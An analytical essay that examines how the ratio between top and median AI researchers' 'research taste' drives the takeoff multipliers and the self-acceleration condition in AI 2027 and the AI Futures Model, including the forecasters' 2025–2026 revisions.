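Scientific careers are a closer comparison, and studies of them often find much larger differences. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of many fields, found that scientific citations, startup valuations, income and media sales are heavy-tailed, meaning a few people or companies account for an unusually large share of the total. In the heavy-tailed fields it examined, the top 1% accounted for from 4% to over 80% of the total. The review contrasts these with less complex jobs such as cook or mail carrier, where a large meta-analysis found thin-tailed distributions.

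The AI Futures Model assumes a narrower spread than any of those heavy-tailed fields has. With a top-to-median ratio of 3.7 on a lognormal curve, the top 1% of researchers have 2.9% of the total taste. A 4% share would require a ratio of about 5.9, and an 80% share would require more than 17,000, though fields that unequal may not follow a lognormal curve.

This doesn't show that the model's ratio is too low, because the review measures eventual results, which depend partly on things outside a researcher's control. A paper can attract citations because it came out at the right moment or because its author was already famous. The relevant input to the model is the expected value of a researcher's choices before the experiments run, which should vary less than the results.

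Skill explains some of the variation in researchers' output. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), science provides the clearest evidence of heavy-tailed output that is partly predictable. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, predict how much contestants later publish. Another study found that early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

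The career advice organization 80,000 Hours suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in such a field could make a person's expected output several times higher. In the AI Futures Model, a researcher at the 95th percentile has only about 1.4 times the taste of one at the 80th. If the true difference were threefold and the distribution were lognormal, the 99.9th percentile would be almost 70 times the median.

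However, a scientific field includes many people whom a leading AI company would never hire, so the spread within a company should be smaller. Publications also reflect how long and how hard people work, how many collaborators they have and how much funding they receive. An AI company already controls funding by deciding how much compute each team gets. The evidence from science makes a ratio well above 3.7 plausible, but it can't show how much of the difference would remain between two researchers at the same company with the same compute.

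### Tests on machine-learning research

The most direct evidence would come from giving many researchers the same problems and compute, then comparing their results. Existing tests do only part of this. Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality, and considers METR's RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering, a valiant attempt with serious limits. RE-Bench's tasks are small and isolated, such as fine-tuning the old language model GPT-2, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code, unclear goals and coordination between many people. A researcher who is only slightly better than others at short, well-defined tasks might be far better at choosing a research direction, or no better.

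TASTE, the 2026 study in which AI safety researchers scored research proposals, tests a skill closer to the one in the forecasts, but its design doesn't separate individual researchers. To estimate human performance, Anthropic randomly chose one researcher's score for each proposal and checked whether the proposal with the higher score was also the one that a different pair of researchers preferred. The two scores in a comparison could come from different people, so the resulting accuracy of 77% is for human experts as a group, with no separate result for the best or the median expert.

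A more conventional method, which compares only proposals that the same additional researcher scored, gives 83% agreement. It covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and it would be larger for individual researchers. Forecasters would also need to convert accuracy into research progress, and that conversion depends on how much the proposals differ in value.

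*TastyBench* ranks published papers by how quickly they gain citations, rather than relying on a few judges' opinions. But a ranking can't show how many times more valuable one paper is than another. *TastyBench* also notes that there has been little previous work on how much AI research would speed up with better taste.

Sherburn's TasteVal benchmark has a more useful unit, the compute needed to match an expert. If a large sample of researchers from one AI company took the test, it would measure the ratio between the best and the median researcher at designing and interpreting experiments, but not at choosing research problems.

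## The ratio as a multiplier on research speed in AI 2027

AI 2027's takeoff forecast estimates the time between successive milestones, from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years a leading company's human researchers would need to build the next AI with no AI help and no new chips. They divided that number by the progress multiplier. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave the rough example of a step that would take people three years. If AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes three-fifths of a year.

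Lifland considers this division sound because the people and the AI start from the same technology, so they face the same diminishing returns. AI 2027's separate forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive misused the multiplier. It assumed that an AI that doubles research speed would also double the rate of software progress indefinitely, even as the easy improvements ran out.

AI 2027's multipliers on research speed are 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The top-to-median ratio accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the SAR's multiplier and for the whole increase from the SAR's 25 to the SIAR's 250.

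### Building up to 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's multiplier in three ways. The ratio's role is clearest in their second method, which starts with an ordinary AI company and changes its staff in four steps.

In the first step, everyone works 30 times faster while the company's chips run at the same speed. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their usual pace if they lost 90% of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a 30-fold cut. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they rounded to 7. (Their formula, 0.4^(log 30/log 10), gives 26%, which would make the factor 7.8.) Using the poll's 60% would have given a factor of 14. Lifland thought the factor should be about 10 because AI doesn't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo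 preferred 7.

The second step adds 30 times as many workers, which gives a factor of 3. The third makes every worker as good as the company's best researcher. This step uses the survey's ratio of 6.25, which the halfway rule reduces to 2.5. The product so far is 7 × 3 × 2.5, or about 53.

The fourth step applies the penalty for lack of diversity, a factor between 0.25 and 0.95, because SARs would mostly be copies of one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the penalty a wild guess. The geometric mean of the two endpoints, 0.49, lowers the total to 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

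The diversity penalty cancels most of the benefit of better researchers. Replacing a varied human staff with copies of its best member would raise research speed by only about 20% (2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 1.2). If the penalty were 0.25, the low end of its range, the replacement would slow research down. The SAR's multiplier therefore comes mostly from the speed and number of its copies, and uncertainty about the penalty matters about as much as uncertainty about the ratio.

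The third method starts from Forethought's March 2024 interviews, in which five researchers imagined a company with 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. The company's compute would keep growing at its recent rate. Each researcher first considered how much sooner the copies would have finished a real project that had lasted at least a month. They then estimated how quickly the copies would make the progress that normally takes three, ten or thirty years.

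The researchers disagreed about how much better experiments could get. One thought many people already choose experiments very well, and that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. Another suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, in which case the extra labour might help to find more of the rare, very valuable ones. Forethought found the five researchers through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent those who expect fairly quick AI progress.

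The interviewees' estimates of the overall speed-up had a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to isolate software progress, since about half of recent AI progress has come from more training compute. Doubling slightly overstates the figure, because if compute supplies half of normal progress and keeps its usual pace, software has to improve nine times as fast, not ten, for the total to be five times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5). Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied the doubled estimate by 2.5, because the interviewers had asked about copies of the existing staff rather than copies of the best researcher. The result was 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

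Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, and settled on 25. The agreement doesn't support the ratio, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5. The agreement also depends on applying the diversity penalty in only one of them. Forethought's scenario keeps the variety of the original staff, so switching to copies of the best researcher should lose diversity there as well. The methods give 26 and 12 if both include the penalty, and 53 and 24 if neither does.

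The first method gave a multiplier of 417. It started with the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 and multiplied it by seven further guesses, such as 1.5 to 3 for catching design errors and stopping failed experiments early, and 2 to 8 for the better taste that comes from having many more researchers think about each decision. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the result aside because it felt too high and they trusted the other two methods more. The factor for researcher quality was 1.5 to 5, with a midpoint of 2.7, close to the 2.5 used elsewhere, so it doesn't explain the high total.

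Kokotajlo and Lifland had good reason to distrust a long chain of multiplied guesses, since the separate estimates from Forethought's interviewees also multiplied to far more than their overall estimates. But the superhuman coder's multiplier comes from the same kind of chain. The calculation gave 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced to 5 after weighing several considerations, including the method's implausible result for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

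### From 25 to 250

The SIAR exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland valued each gap at a factor of 3.25, the survey's ratio for research taste alone, because coding and engineering would no longer limit an AI at this level. Two gaps give a factor of 3.25², or about 10.6, which they rounded to 10, raising the research speed multiplier from 25 to 250.

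This step does not use the halfway rule, because a company run by SARs has a uniform staff and so gets the full benefit of any improvement. A human company already has some of its best researchers, so it gains only part of the gap when everyone else catches up.

The choice between the survey's two ratios matters more for the SIAR than for the SAR. Using 6.25 instead of 3.25 makes two gaps worth a factor of 39 and raises the SIAR's multiplier to nearly 1,000. Using either ratio requires assuming that each gap beyond the best human is worth as much as the gap between real researchers, which the survey could not test.

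The figure for ASI is rougher. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged ASI to be about 1.25 times as far beyond the SIAR as the SIAR is beyond the SAR. At the same rate of gain, that gap would multiply research speed by almost 18 (10^1.25). They cut this to 8 because they expected diminishing returns, which gives ASI an overall multiplier of 2,000.

### Both a yardstick and a speed

In the step from SAR to SIAR, the ratio sets how powerful an AI has to be to count as an SIAR and how much faster research goes as AI approaches that level. A larger ratio doesn't make the SIAR take longer to build in AI 2027, even though it sets a higher target, because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the length of that step without using the ratio.

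AI 2027 assumes that building an AI as good as the company's median researcher would take a total of 10 years of human research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need 5 more years to get from there to the SAR. Cumulative effort would then grow from 10 years to 15, or by 0.58 doublings. The SIAR is two more gaps of the same size beyond the SAR, so AI 2027 assumes that reaching it would take twice as many doublings. Effort would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to 33.75, so people would need about 19 more years.

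Raising the taste ratio from 3.25 to 5 leaves these 19 years unchanged but raises the SIAR's multiplier from 264 to 625 (25 × 5²). In effect, the forecaster has assumed that AI improves faster, because AI still takes five human-only years to cross what is now a wider gap between the median researcher and the best one.

AI 2027 uses the same reasoning to estimate *r*, the number of doublings of research productivity from each doubling of cumulative effort. Citing the survey, it takes the gap between the median researcher and the SAR to be worth a fivefold gain in research speed, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing that by 0.58 doublings of cumulative effort gives an *r* of about 4. But neither of the survey's median answers is 5. The ratio for all skills, 6.25, gives an *r* of 4.5, and the ratio for taste gives 2.9.

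An *r* of 1 corresponds to a ratio of 1.5, because effort also grows by a factor of 1.5 while AI crosses the gap. If the five-year estimate is right, any ratio above 1.5 means that progress speeds itself up once AI does all the research. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for that estimate runs from 1 to 25 years. At 25 years, effort grows from 10 to 35, so the ratio has to exceed 3.5 for progress to accelerate, and the survey's taste ratio of 3.25 would fall just short. Whether AI research will accelerate therefore depends on how long AI takes to cross the human range as well as on the survey's ratio.

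The forecast's numbers imply less acceleration than an *r* of 4 would. From SAR to SIAR, speed rises tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, while effort doubles 1.17 times, which makes *r* about 2.8. From SIAR to ASI, speed rises eightfold over 95 human-only years, which makes *r* about 1.6. AI Futures Project later said the AI 2027 model had used almost the same *r* values, 2.77 and 1.56, at different points.

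### How far the dates move

To convert human-only years into calendar time, Kokotajlo and Lifland made the multiplier rise exponentially along each step, so that every equal share of the path multiplies research speed by the same amount. If people would need *H* years, the multiplier starts at *m* and it grows by a factor of *G*, then the calendar time is

*H* / (*m* × ln *G*) × (1 − 1/*G*).

From SAR to SIAR, *H* is 19, *m* is 25 and *G* is 10. The formula gives 19/57.6 × 0.9, or 0.30 years, which matches the published median of 0.3.

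The table shows how the result changes with the taste ratio. In the third column, the path stays at 19 human-only years, as in AI 2027. In the fourth, *r* stays at 2.9 and the length of the path changes.

| Taste ratio | SIAR multiplier | Years from SAR to SIAR, path fixed | Years from SAR to SIAR, *r* fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 3.25 | 264 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 625 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

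With the path fixed, raising the ratio from 2 to 5 makes the SIAR's multiplier more than six times as large but brings its arrival forward by only about two months. The date moves little because the company spends most of the time near the start of the path, where research is slowest. In the published forecast, the first half of the 19 years takes about three-quarters of the calendar time, and the multiplier stays below 80 during that half. A more powerful SIAR mainly speeds up the last part of the path, which already took little time.

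The ratio for all skills has an even smaller effect on dates. If it were 4 instead of 6.25, the halfway rule would give 2 instead of 2.5, and the SAR's multiplier would fall from 25 to 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected people to need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the SAR. Those four years would take 0.40 calendar years if the multiplier rose from 5 to 25, and 0.43 if it rose from 5 to 20, a delay of less than two weeks. The step from SAR to SIAR would take 25% longer, adding about four weeks. By comparison, halving the superhuman coder's multiplier to 2.5 would delay the SAR by almost three months.

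The human-only years affect the forecast far more than any of these. Calendar time is proportional to them, and their 80% interval for the step from SAR to SIAR is 2.3 to 380 years, which the formula converts to between two weeks and six years of calendar time. In the AXRP interview, Lifland called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

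The fourth column of the table shows that even the direction of the ratio's effect depends on this part of the forecast. If each doubling of effort always gives 2.9 doublings of research speed, then at a ratio of 5, people would need 7.4 years to get from the median researcher to the best and another 35 to reach the SIAR. At a ratio of 2, they would need only 2.7 years and then 7.8. In this case, a larger ratio delays the SIAR because it moves the milestone further away. The AI that reaches it is also much more powerful, so SIAR dates from different forecasts are comparable only if the forecasts use the same ratio.

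The published date ranges don't account for uncertainty about the ratio, because Kokotajlo and Lifland ran out of time to model uncertainty in the multipliers. Each simulation drew a different number of human-only years but used the same multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000.

Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland asked for separate estimates, seem to have expected much smaller multipliers. Their combined median for the step from SAR to SIAR was 11.5 human-only years, shorter than the 19 in the main forecast, but their median for the actual time was a full calendar year. Dividing the first median by the second suggests an average speed-up of about 12, compared with about 63 for the main forecast.

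### Objections to the multipliers

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, Steve Newman argued that speed-ups of 25 to 2,000 times are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every part of AI development, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs as well as choosing and running experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued in reply to the Amdahl's law objection that better experiments can make up for slow coding, but Newman doubted that they could make up for every other slow activity. An example in the comments on Newman's critique divides AI development into 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at its old speed, so AI can make the whole process at most 100 times faster.

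Greenblatt replied in the same comments that the definitions of the milestones rule this out. An SAR must be better than the best human researchers at every part of their work, including any part that would otherwise slow the rest. In a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this reading and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

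The reply preserves the multipliers by making the milestones harder to reach, which moves the difficulty into the human-only years. Newman agreed, and thought the broader definitions might justify a longer wait for the early milestones. Lifland said in the discussion that the milestones cover what researchers and engineers do now, and was inclined to treat data collection separately. An SAR could therefore meet the definition and still have to wait for data.

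The definitions also don't settle how much a fixed supply of compute limits progress, which Greenblatt considered the important question. Greenblatt guessed that a median employee of an AI company is probably 10 times worse than the best at using compute, a much larger ratio than the survey's 3.25. An SIAR would then be about 100 times better at it than the best employee. In the AI 2027 calculation, the tenfold ratio would raise the SIAR's multiplier to 2,500 and shorten the step from SAR to SIAR to about two months. Greenblatt thought a hundredfold gain over the best employee was reasonable, since returns to better taste don't seem to be slowing at the top of the human range, but acknowledged that the extrapolation looks aggressive.

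Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, answers the compute objection in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently, and that about half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. That progress shows that researchers can get more out of each chip, but it provides little evidence about the ratio, because it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having excellent researchers rather than ordinary ones, or from having more chips to experiment on.

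Newman still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, but allowed that this might be a failure of intuition. At 2,000 times normal speed, even a minor shortage of data or a small task that AI does poorly could hold up everything else. One reply in the discussion was that research taste multiplies the value of all the work and doesn't depend on many separate activities, so a single bottleneck is less likely to limit it. This is a fair defence of the increase from 25 to 250, which comes entirely from taste, but a weaker defence of the initial 25, which relies on speed and numbers.

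In the AI 2027 scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Others have asked why it shouldn't stop rising at a much lower level. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it has to level off somewhere, but say they put little effort into estimating where because a limit of 1,000 would leave the story much the same. By the formula, their claim holds for the dates. If the multiplier rose from 250 to only 1,000 on the way to ASI, that step would take 0.21 years instead of 0.16, a delay of less than three weeks.

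Kokotajlo and Lifland also doubt that very large multipliers have a clear meaning. The multiplier compares AI with unaided people, and AI may eventually make discoveries in some areas that unaided people never would. The multiplier in those areas would be infinite. They suggest reading a figure like 1,000,000 as a rough average over areas where the multiplier is about 1,000 and areas where it is infinite.

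Newman's other main complaint was that the forecast depends on a long series of guesses, so the final answer deserves less confidence than any single guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is so little evidence.

### What the forecasters changed

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced most of this method. An SAR now has to match the best researcher's taste while using 1% of the company's compute, and must also be able to take over all the coding. It no longer needs the extra speed and numbers behind the factors of 7 and 3. The new model lets the company's supply of chips grow, whereas AI 2027 held it fixed. It also simulates how research effort turns into better software, instead of relying on guesses about human-only years.

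The top-to-median ratio remains an explicit input in the new model. Its median takeoff is slower than AI 2027's. The new model also has a lower estimate of how strongly progress speeds itself up, and AI Futures Project attributes most of that drop to how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, which is a separate input. AI 2027 didn't estimate that rate separately, which instead followed from the ratio and the guess that people would need five years to take AI from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's.

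## The ratio as a value per standard deviation in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model converts the top-to-median ratio into the value of one standard deviation (SD) of research taste. A second input, the taste slope, is how many SDs AI gains as its effective compute grows. Together, these inputs determine how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

### From taste to software progress

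The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and puts the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. On its lognormal curve, a researcher *s* SDs above the median has a taste of

3.7^(*s*/3.09),

and each SD multiplies taste by about 1.53.

The model places AI systems on the same SD scale as human researchers. Kwa set out the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* after discussing them with the team. Each tenfold increase in an AI's effective compute adds the same number of SDs. The December 2025 medians imply an increase of about 1.35 SDs, which multiplies taste by 1.77. At that rate, an AI with the median researcher's taste needs about 200 times as much effective compute to match the best researcher, and about 7.5 million times as much to become a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is 9.27 SDs above the median.

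Better AI taste has little effect at first, because the model averages taste across the staff and AI replaces only the people it surpasses. Moving an AI from two SDs below the median to one SD below raises the company's taste by less than 2%. Moving it from the median to one SD above raises the company's taste by 30%. Once AI has surpassed nearly everyone, each further SD raises the company's taste by the full 53%.

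Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, or how many experiments the company gets through. Throughput combines coding labour with experiment compute, and a shortage of either limits the value of having more of the other. There is therefore a limit to how much even unlimited coding would speed up research. Lifland recalled a limit of about 15 times in the AXRP interview, and the model's 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. Doubling taste doubles research effort even when there are no spare chips, which is why Lifland expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from taste.

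Multiplying taste by throughput assumes that they are separate. Kwa suggested that a superhuman researcher might also learn to run each experiment on less compute, which would raise throughput, but wasn't sure whether this would differ from having better taste.

Research effort accumulates into a stock of research. The model converts this into better software with the Jones model, an equation that economists use to describe how research drives growth:

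d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × research effort.

Here *S* is software efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which raises AI's taste, which increases research effort again.

### When better taste speeds itself up

A taste-only singularity occurs if this loop accelerates with no added compute or coding. This happens if *m* is greater than β, where *m* is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β is the number of times the research stock has to double for software efficiency to double.

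To see why, suppose that AI's taste has just doubled. For it to double again, software efficiency has to double 1/*m* times, so the research stock has to double β/*m* times. The new doubling therefore requires 2^(β/*m*) times as much research as the previous one. But AI now has twice the taste, so the company does research twice as fast. The length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before is

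*b* = 2^(β/*m*) / 2 = 2^(β/*m* − 1).

If *m* equals β, each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If *m* is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

AI Futures Project calculates *b* for its median case as 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1), or about 1.21. Matching this to the formula gives a β of 0.315 and an *m* of 0.248. Each doubling of taste requires 2.4 times as much research as the last, but the company does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. The median values therefore don't produce a taste-only singularity.

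The limiting term is *m*. Each doubling of software efficiency raises taste by only 19% (2^0.248 = 1.19), too little to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This holds even with β at 0.315, which gives about 3.2 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of the research stock, a fairly aggressive estimate according to AI Futures Project. Lifland told AXRP that the team sets β by starting the simulation in the 2010s and matching it to the progress that followed.

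The fraction *m*/β corresponds to *r* in AI 2027 and is 0.79 in the new model's median case. AI 2027's values for *r* give a *b* of 0.64 to 0.78, so each doubling took roughly two-thirds to four-fifths as long as the one before.

The formula can't produce a *b* below 0.5. Even if ideas got no harder to find, each doubling would require as much research as the last, so doing that research twice as fast would only halve the time. AI Futures Project calls this a limitation, but the model still allows very fast takeoffs. If *b* stayed at 0.5, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into twice the length of the first.

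### The break-even ratio

The top-to-median ratio enters this condition through *m*. If AI gains *k* SDs for each tenfold increase in effective compute, then

*m* = *k* × log₁₀(ratio) / 3.09.

With an *m* of 0.248 and a ratio of 3.7, *k* is the 1.35 SDs given earlier. If *k* stays fixed, *m* is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, so squaring the ratio doubles *m*. Raising *m* to 0.315 requires a 27% larger logarithm, which means a ratio of about 5.3 (3.7^1.27).

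The table extends this calculation to other ratios. Its figures are calculated from the published medians rather than by running the full model, and they ignore limits on taste, growth in compute and improvements in coding. The last column compares how long the company takes to reach an SIAR, starting with an AI that has the median researcher's taste and already makes all the company's research choices. With compute fixed, software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *S*^(*m* − β), so the time it takes to grow by a factor of *F* is proportional to (*F*^(β − *m*) − 1)/(β − *m*). *F* is the 7.5-million-fold increase from the median researcher's level to an SIAR.

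| Top-to-median ratio | Value of one SD | *m* | *b* | Time to SIAR (3.7 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.131 | 2.63 | 3.3 |
| 3.25 | 1.46 | 0.223 | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| 3.7 | 1.53 | 0.248 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 5.27 | 1.71 | 0.315 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 6.25 | 1.81 | 0.347 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 0.436 | 0.82 | 0.25 |

The break-even ratio lies between the AI 2027 survey's median answers for taste (3.25) and for all skills (6.25). At the taste figure, the model's median case falls well short of acceleration. But eight answers are too few to rule out a taste ratio of 5.5, and the median case would clearly accelerate if the best employees use compute ten times as well as the median, as Greenblatt guesses. The surveys are therefore not enough to determine whether the model's median case accelerates.

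The times in the last column fall steadily, with no sudden drop at the break-even ratio of 5.27, so crossing it makes less difference than the word "singularity" suggests. At a ratio of 6.25, each doubling takes 0.937 times as long as the one before (*b* = 0.937), and all the doublings together take about 16 times as long as the first (1/(1 − 0.937)). With AI 2027's rough figure of 0.7 for *b*, they would take only 3.3 times as long as the first.

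A *b* of 0.7 would require a ratio of about 31 with the other medians unchanged. This supports AI Futures Project's view that the new model is less aggressive mainly because of its estimate of how fast AI gains taste. Even AI 2027's larger ratio of 6.25 would restore only part of the lost acceleration.

The ratio affects dates much more in this model than it did in AI 2027, where raising it from 2 to 5 brought the SIAR forward by only about two months. A higher ratio now makes each gain in software efficiency more valuable for producing the next one, and the effect compounds over the whole path. Dates respond less to the ratio in the full model than in the table, because a company's compute keeps growing even when its taste improves slowly. AI Futures Project says this compute growth makes takeoff faster than in AI 2027 at a similar *b*.

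All these figures also depend on each SD being worth the same, even far above the best human. Kwa had no idea whether someone nine SDs above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good (3.7^(9/3)). Lifland replied that the full model limits taste, so the gains eventually shrink, but a constant value per SD is a good approximation around the human range.

The 12-person survey gives this some support. Lifland compared the value of an SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the value of one between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the best researcher was the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. Both are close to 1, the ratio a lognormal distribution implies. But the survey only covers researchers up to the best one, about 3 SDs above the median, and two-thirds of the distance from the median to the SIAR is beyond that.

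### What the length of takeoff depends on

The forecast comes from many simulations, each with its own input values. With Lifland's December 2025 estimates, 38% of the simulations have a taste-only singularity, and 17% have a *b* below 0.7, which makes those at least as aggressive as AI 2027. Many of the others still reach artificial superintelligence (ASI) fairly quickly. The median time from an Automated Coder (AC) to ASI is about five years, and 26% of simulations take less than a year.

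Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts. The model's probability of getting from an AC to ASI within three years was 43%. Lifland raised it to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Those effects could shorten a takeoff even without a taste-only singularity. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from an AC to ASI and an 80th percentile of about ten years.

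AI Futures Project also tested which inputs matter most. By Kwa's summary of that sensitivity analysis, the time from an AC to ASI depends very strongly on the taste slope. The top-to-median ratio is one of six other inputs that could stretch the time beyond six and a half years. The rest are:

- how far above the best researcher an AI has to be to match top experts in nearly every field;
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024;
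- how much research slows with a tenth of the experiment compute;
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding;
- how much research taste an AC has when it arrives.

The ratio can decide the outcome of the median case and still matter less than the slope overall. In that case every other input is at its median, and *m* is fairly close to β, so a moderate change in the ratio is enough to change the outcome. Most simulations don't start so close to the boundary. If the slope is half its median value, the break-even ratio rises from 5.3 to 28, far above any of the survey medians. If the slope is 1.5 times its median value, the break-even ratio falls to 3.0, and even AI 2027's taste ratio of 3.25 produces a singularity. The break-even ratio also depends on β, and is about 8 if β is a quarter higher and 3.5 if it is a quarter lower.

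The logarithm also weakens the ratio's effect. Doubling the ratio from 3.7 to 7.4 raises *m* by only 53%, while doubling the slope doubles *m*. Unlike a higher ratio, a steeper slope reduces the effective compute AI needs to reach each milestone, because the milestones lie at fixed numbers of SDs.

By the formula behind the table's last column, raising the ratio by 69%, from 3.7 to 6.25, shortens the time to an SIAR by 56%. Raising the slope by 40% gives the same *m* but shortens the time by 66%, because the path is also shorter. Raising the slope by 69% shortens the time by 79%.

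An input's rank in a sensitivity analysis also depends on how uncertain the forecasters are about it. Lifland told AXRP that the slope was the most important input for judging whether a very fast takeoff will happen. The team estimated the slope indirectly, from how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other areas.

The length of takeoff also depends on when it starts. When Kwa changed an input that controls how quickly AI learns to handle longer coding tasks, the time from an AC to ASI rose from 2.7 years to more than four, even though the input is supposed to affect only the period before the AC. A member of the team guessed that the later start was responsible, because compute grows more slowly in the model's later years. To check, they delayed the AC in two ways. Takeoff ran from January 2040 to March 2044 in one run and from December 2039 to February 2044 in the other. Both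 took four years and two months, which fits the explanation. A forecaster could therefore add more than a year to takeoff without changing any estimate of research taste.

Early takeoffs also tend to be faster in the model because they more often have a low *b*. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* below AI 2027's median figure, about twice the share among all simulations. The team partly built this in by assuming that if AI's coding improves quickly, its taste probably does too. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that earlier takeoffs would be faster overall, because a later one would start with far more compute already built.

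A sensitivity analysis can compare inputs only within the model's chosen equations. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff than for the arrival of an AC, and when it came out he thought that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular inputs. The modelling choice that matters most for the ratio is probably multiplying taste by throughput, because this lets better taste overcome any shortage of compute.

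### Revisions in 2026

The first revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came out in April and did not change the ratio. It moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because AI had improved quickly at coding. For the period after the AC, it reported only minor changes to Kokotajlo's inputs, which made takeoff slightly faster. An earlier AC should also shorten takeoff somewhat through the start-date effect.

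AI Futures Project published a larger revision on 16 August 2026. Lifland raised the median ratio from 3.7 to 4 and the median taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo kept a ratio of 4 and a slope of 3. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's builders, published estimates for the first time, with a ratio of 4.35 and a slope of 2.69. (A slope of 2.1 is larger than the 1.35 SDs per tenfold increase given earlier, so it must refer to a larger increase in effective compute, of about 36-fold if both figures describe the same median case.)

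The table applies the formula for *b* to these values. It assumes that everyone shares the December β of 0.315 and that the slope still refers to the same increase in effective compute.

| Forecaster | Ratio | Taste slope | *m* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.248 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.288 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 4.35 | 2.69 | 0.357 | 0.92 |
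| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 4 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.89 |

On these figures, Lifland's median case still falls just short of a taste-only singularity, while the other two forecasters' median cases produce one. The forecasters now nearly agree on the ratio between top and median human researchers. Their remaining disagreement about taste is almost entirely about the slope, or how fast AI acquires it. Replacing Lifland's ratio with Halstead's would raise *m* by only 6%, whereas replacing Lifland's slope with Kokotajlo's would raise it by 30%.

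Lifland changed both numbers after seeing early results from TasteVal, the benchmark that compares AI's experimental taste with human experts'. The team said the reason was that AI taste was improving faster than they had thought. That is a good reason to raise the slope, but a weaker one to raise the ratio, which describes differences between people. TasteVal included 24 human experts, with at least two on each task, so it may have provided some evidence about those differences, but the team didn't explain how the results supported a ratio of 4.

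The August revision also slowed takeoff by requiring the company to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. In the formula for *b*, each improvement takes effect at once. If doublings keep getting shorter, they eventually take less time than a training run, which then limits the pace however good the AI's taste is. The change makes very fast takeoffs less likely and so reduces the benefit of a high ratio.

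Halstead's personal forecast weakens the ratio's effect further. In a quarter of simulations, Halstead sets a minimum of six months between an AC and AI that matches top experts in nearly every field, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. Halstead also sets a maximum takeoff length in each simulation, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. These bounds restrict how much a high ratio can shorten a takeoff or a low one can lengthen it.

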